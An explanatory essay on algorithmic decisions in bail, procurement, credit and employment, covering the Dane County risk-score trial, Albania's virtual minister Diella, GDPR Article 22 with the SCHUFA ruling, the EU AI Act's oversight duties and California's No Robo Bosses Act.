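Suppose two men have identical records, and a judge releases one but jails the other for threatening a witness in the corridor. The threat isn't in the data. A program that learns from the released man's good conduct will predict that the jailed man was safe to release too, and a simulation that also assumes the two men pose the same risk will count releasing him as a correction of the judge's mistake.

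Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided the problem by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others and that courts assign cases to them more or less at random. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 of 100 people, of whom 18 fail to appear, while a strict judge with similar cases releases 80, of whom 14 fail to appear. The program ranks the lenient judge's 90 by risk and picks the riskiest ten to jail as well. If seven of those ten failed to appear, 11 failures remain among the other 80. The program would then have jailed 20 people, as the strict judge did, with three fewer failures, and the comparison doesn't require guessing how any jailed person would have behaved.

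This comparison is strong evidence that a program can choose better than strict judges which additional people to jail. It doesn't show whether the program should release the ten people whom even the lenient judge jailed. The headline figures involve releasing people like these, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate their behaviour from that of similar people whom judges had released. They tested how much unseen differences between the two groups might matter and still found gains, but a simulation can't replace testing the program in a court.

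### A risk score in Dane County

Dane County in Wisconsin tried a much simpler tool called the Public Safety Assessment. It uses nine facts about a person's age, current charge and criminal history to score the risk that he will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. It doesn't use race or gender. A fixed formula then combines the scores with local policies to recommend releasing the person either on a signature or on payment of cash bail.

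From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers showed the tool's recommendation to court commissioners, the officials who decide bail, in a randomly chosen half of first hearings. Commissioners may use the tool's scores but don't have to follow them, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial, about 40 percent of the total. They call the officials judges:

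| | Judge didn't see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Formula recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge and formula agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Seeing the recommendation made judges agree with it slightly more often, but they set cash bail about as often as before. The formula's recommendations were considerably harsher than the judges' decisions.

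To find out whether the judges' decisions had improved, Ben-Michael and colleagues had to deal with selective labels. The court learns of a judge's mistake when he releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when he demands cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it.

Randomisation lets researchers compare the hidden mistakes without counting them. Imagine two groups of 100 people, where *N* people in each group would behave well if released on a signature. Nobody knows *N*, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. Suppose judges without the score release 70 of the people who would behave well, and judges with it release 73. The number who face cash bail unnecessarily is then *N* – 70 in the first group and *N* – 73 in the second. Using the score has therefore prevented three needless demands for bail, whatever *N* is.

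In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score didn't significantly reduce either kind of mistake, or the total. It didn't make the judges' decisions clearly worse either.

They also asked how the formula would have done on its own. No court had used it that way, so they could calculate only a range of possible results. Across that range, using the formula alone would clearly have required cash bail from more people who didn't need it. The increase was especially large for non-white people, even though race was not one of the formula's inputs.

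Whether the judges were better overall depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The evidence favours the judges if demanding bail unnecessarily is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing a person who then misses court. For violent crime, it favours them even if an unnecessary demand for bail is only 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who goes on to commit it. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the evidence favoured the formula alone. For someone who cares almost entirely about preventing crime, the data don't clearly favour either the judges or the formula.

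The researchers repeated the comparison with Llama 3, a language model. They told it to act as a judge in Dane County and gave it the same facts as the formula. It too would have demanded much more unnecessary cash bail than the judges did. Llama 3 is very old by 2026 standards, so this result is weak evidence about newer models. But a newer model given only these facts would still know less than a judge who has met the defendant.

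### Better predictions and better outcomes

Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) reported the final results of the same trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The tool influenced officials' decisions. When its score indicated a high risk of new crime (5 out of 6), officials released 45 percent of people on a signature if they saw the score, compared with 58 percent if they didn't. But 28 percent of people in the group with the score committed a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27 percent in the group without it, a difference that is probably due to chance. The tool had no significant effect on violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

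Griffin and colleagues suggest two explanations. The score may have been bad at identifying risk in Dane County, since people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low ones. Or bail may make little difference to behaviour. They estimate that only about five percent of those arrested would misbehave if released on a signature but not if they had to pay cash. The other 95 percent would behave the same way whatever the official decided.

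If the second explanation is right, even a perfect risk score would achieve little, because it predicts what a person will do, while a decision-maker needs to know what difference each action would make. For example, a man who will certainly miss court because he has nowhere to live and never receives his letters should get a very high risk score. Demanding $500 from him won't get him to court, but a text message on the morning of the hearing might. A better list of actions would include options like this, which the formula left out.

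The trial doesn't refute Kleinberg and colleagues, who simulated a more sophisticated program in another city. Their program made the decision itself, and it sent people to jail rather than asking them for money. Someone in jail can't miss court, so accurate predictions could have more effect in that setting. But the trial does show that a promising prediction may not lead to a better outcome.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined bail decisions in which judges overrode an algorithm. They found that about 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10 percent did better, apparently because they made good use of information it didn't have. A court that could identify those judges would want them to make the final decision. The rest might do more good by following the algorithm's recommendation,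 provided the algorithm was a good one.

Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider research on AI in criminal courts and concluded that AI has had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Dyevre recommends asking separately how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than judges, and what judges do once they have it. Predicting well, and better than judges, would help qualify a machine to make decisions itself, but the usefulness of a machine that only advises depends on what judges do with its advice.

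### A minister without cousins

On 11 September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, introduced a virtual minister called Diella and promised that it would take charge of government contracts for goods and services. According to the Hungarian news site 444's *Mesterséges intelligenciával generált miniszter került az albán kormányba* (2025), Rama said ministries would gradually hand over decisions about tenders, Diella would evaluate the bids, and procurement would become "100 percent" free of corruption.

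Diella had already been working since early that year as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services, where it later appeared in traditional dress with the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha. In February 2026 Bisha sued the government and asked a court to suspend the virtual minister. She said her contract covered only the assistant, as Tirana Times reported in *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026). The government called the lawsuit meaningless.

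Rama argues for Diella on the grounds that it has no interests of its own. Kosmo's *Albaniens KI-Ministerin vor Gericht* reports his argument that Diella has no cousins and so can't practise the nepotism that is common in Albania. He also called Diella his daughter and said she was "very loyal" to her father. He was at least partly joking, but a losing bidder would fear a procurement system that was loyal to the head of government.

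The people who control such a system can have relatives to favour even if the system has none. AKSHI, the agency behind Diella, handles the government's digital services and answers directly to the prime minister. In December 2025, according to Kosmo, AKSHI's director and her deputy were under house arrest on suspicion of steering contracts to favoured companies. Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* reports that prosecutors allege the two women took part in a structured criminal group, that tenders favoured certain companies through unlawful criteria, and that other members of the group intimidated rival bidders into withdrawing their appeals. Prosecutors have seized assets worth 40 million euros from five of the accused. No verdict has been reported. The accusations concern people at the agency and in business, and nobody has accused Diella of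 rigging a tender.

The alleged methods show that an incorruptible evaluator might achieve little. Suppose two companies bid for a contract to maintain government computers, one for 10 million euros and the other for 9 million. An official who wants the more expensive company to win adds a requirement that bidders have already completed two projects for the agency, which the cheaper company hasn't done. A program could apply the published criteria perfectly and still award the contract to the more expensive company. If someone then threatens the cheaper company's owner until he withdraws his appeal, the program will have no complaint to review.

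A machine could still put its speed to good use by detecting when one company keeps winning under unusual conditions, or when rivals keep withdrawing, and alerting an investigator. But it would need data and permission to examine the agency that runs it, and somebody outside the agency would have to receive the warning.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees that made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026. In its reasons, published on 9 November, it said that the decrees were not general rules of the kind it could review in this way, and that the members had no standing to bring a dispute about the powers of institutions. ATV's *Пропао покушај разрјешења албанске АИ министарке* notes that the court therefore did not confirm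 that the appointment was constitutional.

According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën"* (2026), the court found that Diella is an AI platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, and that the decrees hadn't made it a member of the government. The court described it as a tool for processing procurement data faster. Using such a tool can't transfer a public power to it, and the official or body that legally holds the power remains responsible for whatever officials do with the tool. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that public bodies must ensure human oversight and be able to suspend an AI system if someone may have manipulated its data.

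Two judges dissented. They would have considered the merits of the case, and they argued that a minister must be a human being who carries political and legal responsibility.

Rama had announced a machine that would make decisions and hold one of the most accountable positions in a state. As the court describes it, Diella is an adviser with a minister's title. The majority and the dissenters disagreed about whether the court could hear the case, but both left responsibility with humans. That gives some protection against a responsibility gap, as long as citizens can find out which official made a particular decision.

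### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to get a human to intervene, express their view and contest the decision.

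The word "solely" seems to leave an easy loophole. A bank could have a program score applicants, have an employee reject everyone below a certain score, and say that a human made the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on such a case in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German company that rates people's creditworthiness, had given a woman a poor score, and a bank had refused her a loan. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information to the bank, which made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in the law's protection, because the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and SCHUFA wouldn't be required to explain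 it.

This ruling fits the distinction between roles better than job titles do. If a doctor nearly always gives the bed to the patient whom the program ranks first, the ranking may count as the decision even though she signs the form. It probably doesn't if she often departs from the ranking for reasons of her own. The hospital would also have less room than a bank to use Article 22's exceptions, because automated decisions based on health data need the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

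Article 22 therefore allows machines to advise, but lets them decide only under one of the exceptions. The organisation that uses the personal data, not the machine, is responsible for the result.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of AI systems that the act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems that rank emergency patients, assess creditworthiness or help employers decide whom to dismiss. The person overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of any tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

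Article 14 allows a program to advise a person or to make decisions itself under a person's supervision. For example, a program could assign beds while a doctor supervised it and intervened when something looked wrong, provided Article 22 also permitted that. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as credit and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

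### Firing by machine

California has a stricter rule for a narrower set of decisions. On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law known as the No Robo Bosses Act, which forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026). The state labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce it, as ITPro reports in *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026).

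An employer may still rely *primarily* on a system if a human reviewer corroborates the decision. The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) explains that the reviewer can use the information behind the system's output or other evidence, such as personnel files and interviews. If she can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it. The employer must notify the employee in writing that it relied primarily on a system, and name a person to contact. The employee can ask for a description of the data the system used about him.

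The law allows a machine to advise on discipline and dismissal but not to decide them. It doesn't cover hiring, promotion or the assignment of work. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, partly because he thought it would burden businesses that used harmless tools.

*California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026), also from the National Law Review, gives an example of how review should work. A program reads timecards and reports that an employee is often absent. A reviewer checks the employee's file and finds that he is on protected leave, so the employer can't use the report against him.

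In this example the reviewer looks in the right place. She could instead have checked the timecards again, seen that the man was absent on every day the program listed, and concluded that she had corroborated its output. The timecards are accurate, but the program's mistake comes from what they leave out. A review that uses only the program's own data will miss the errors of relevance that worried Stahl.

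It may also matter whether reviewers judge a case before or after seeing the AI's assessment. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes two experiments in which people judged legal cases from witness testimony, with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. When the system was wrong, people who had already made a judgment stayed closer to the testimony than people who saw its assessment first. Seeing a correct assessment first appeared to help in one experiment, but the larger experiment found no significant benefit.

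Under California's law, the reviewer will usually start after the program has flagged somebody. An employer who wanted her to notice the protected leave could give her the man's whole file without the program's conclusion and ask whether anything in it justified disciplining him.
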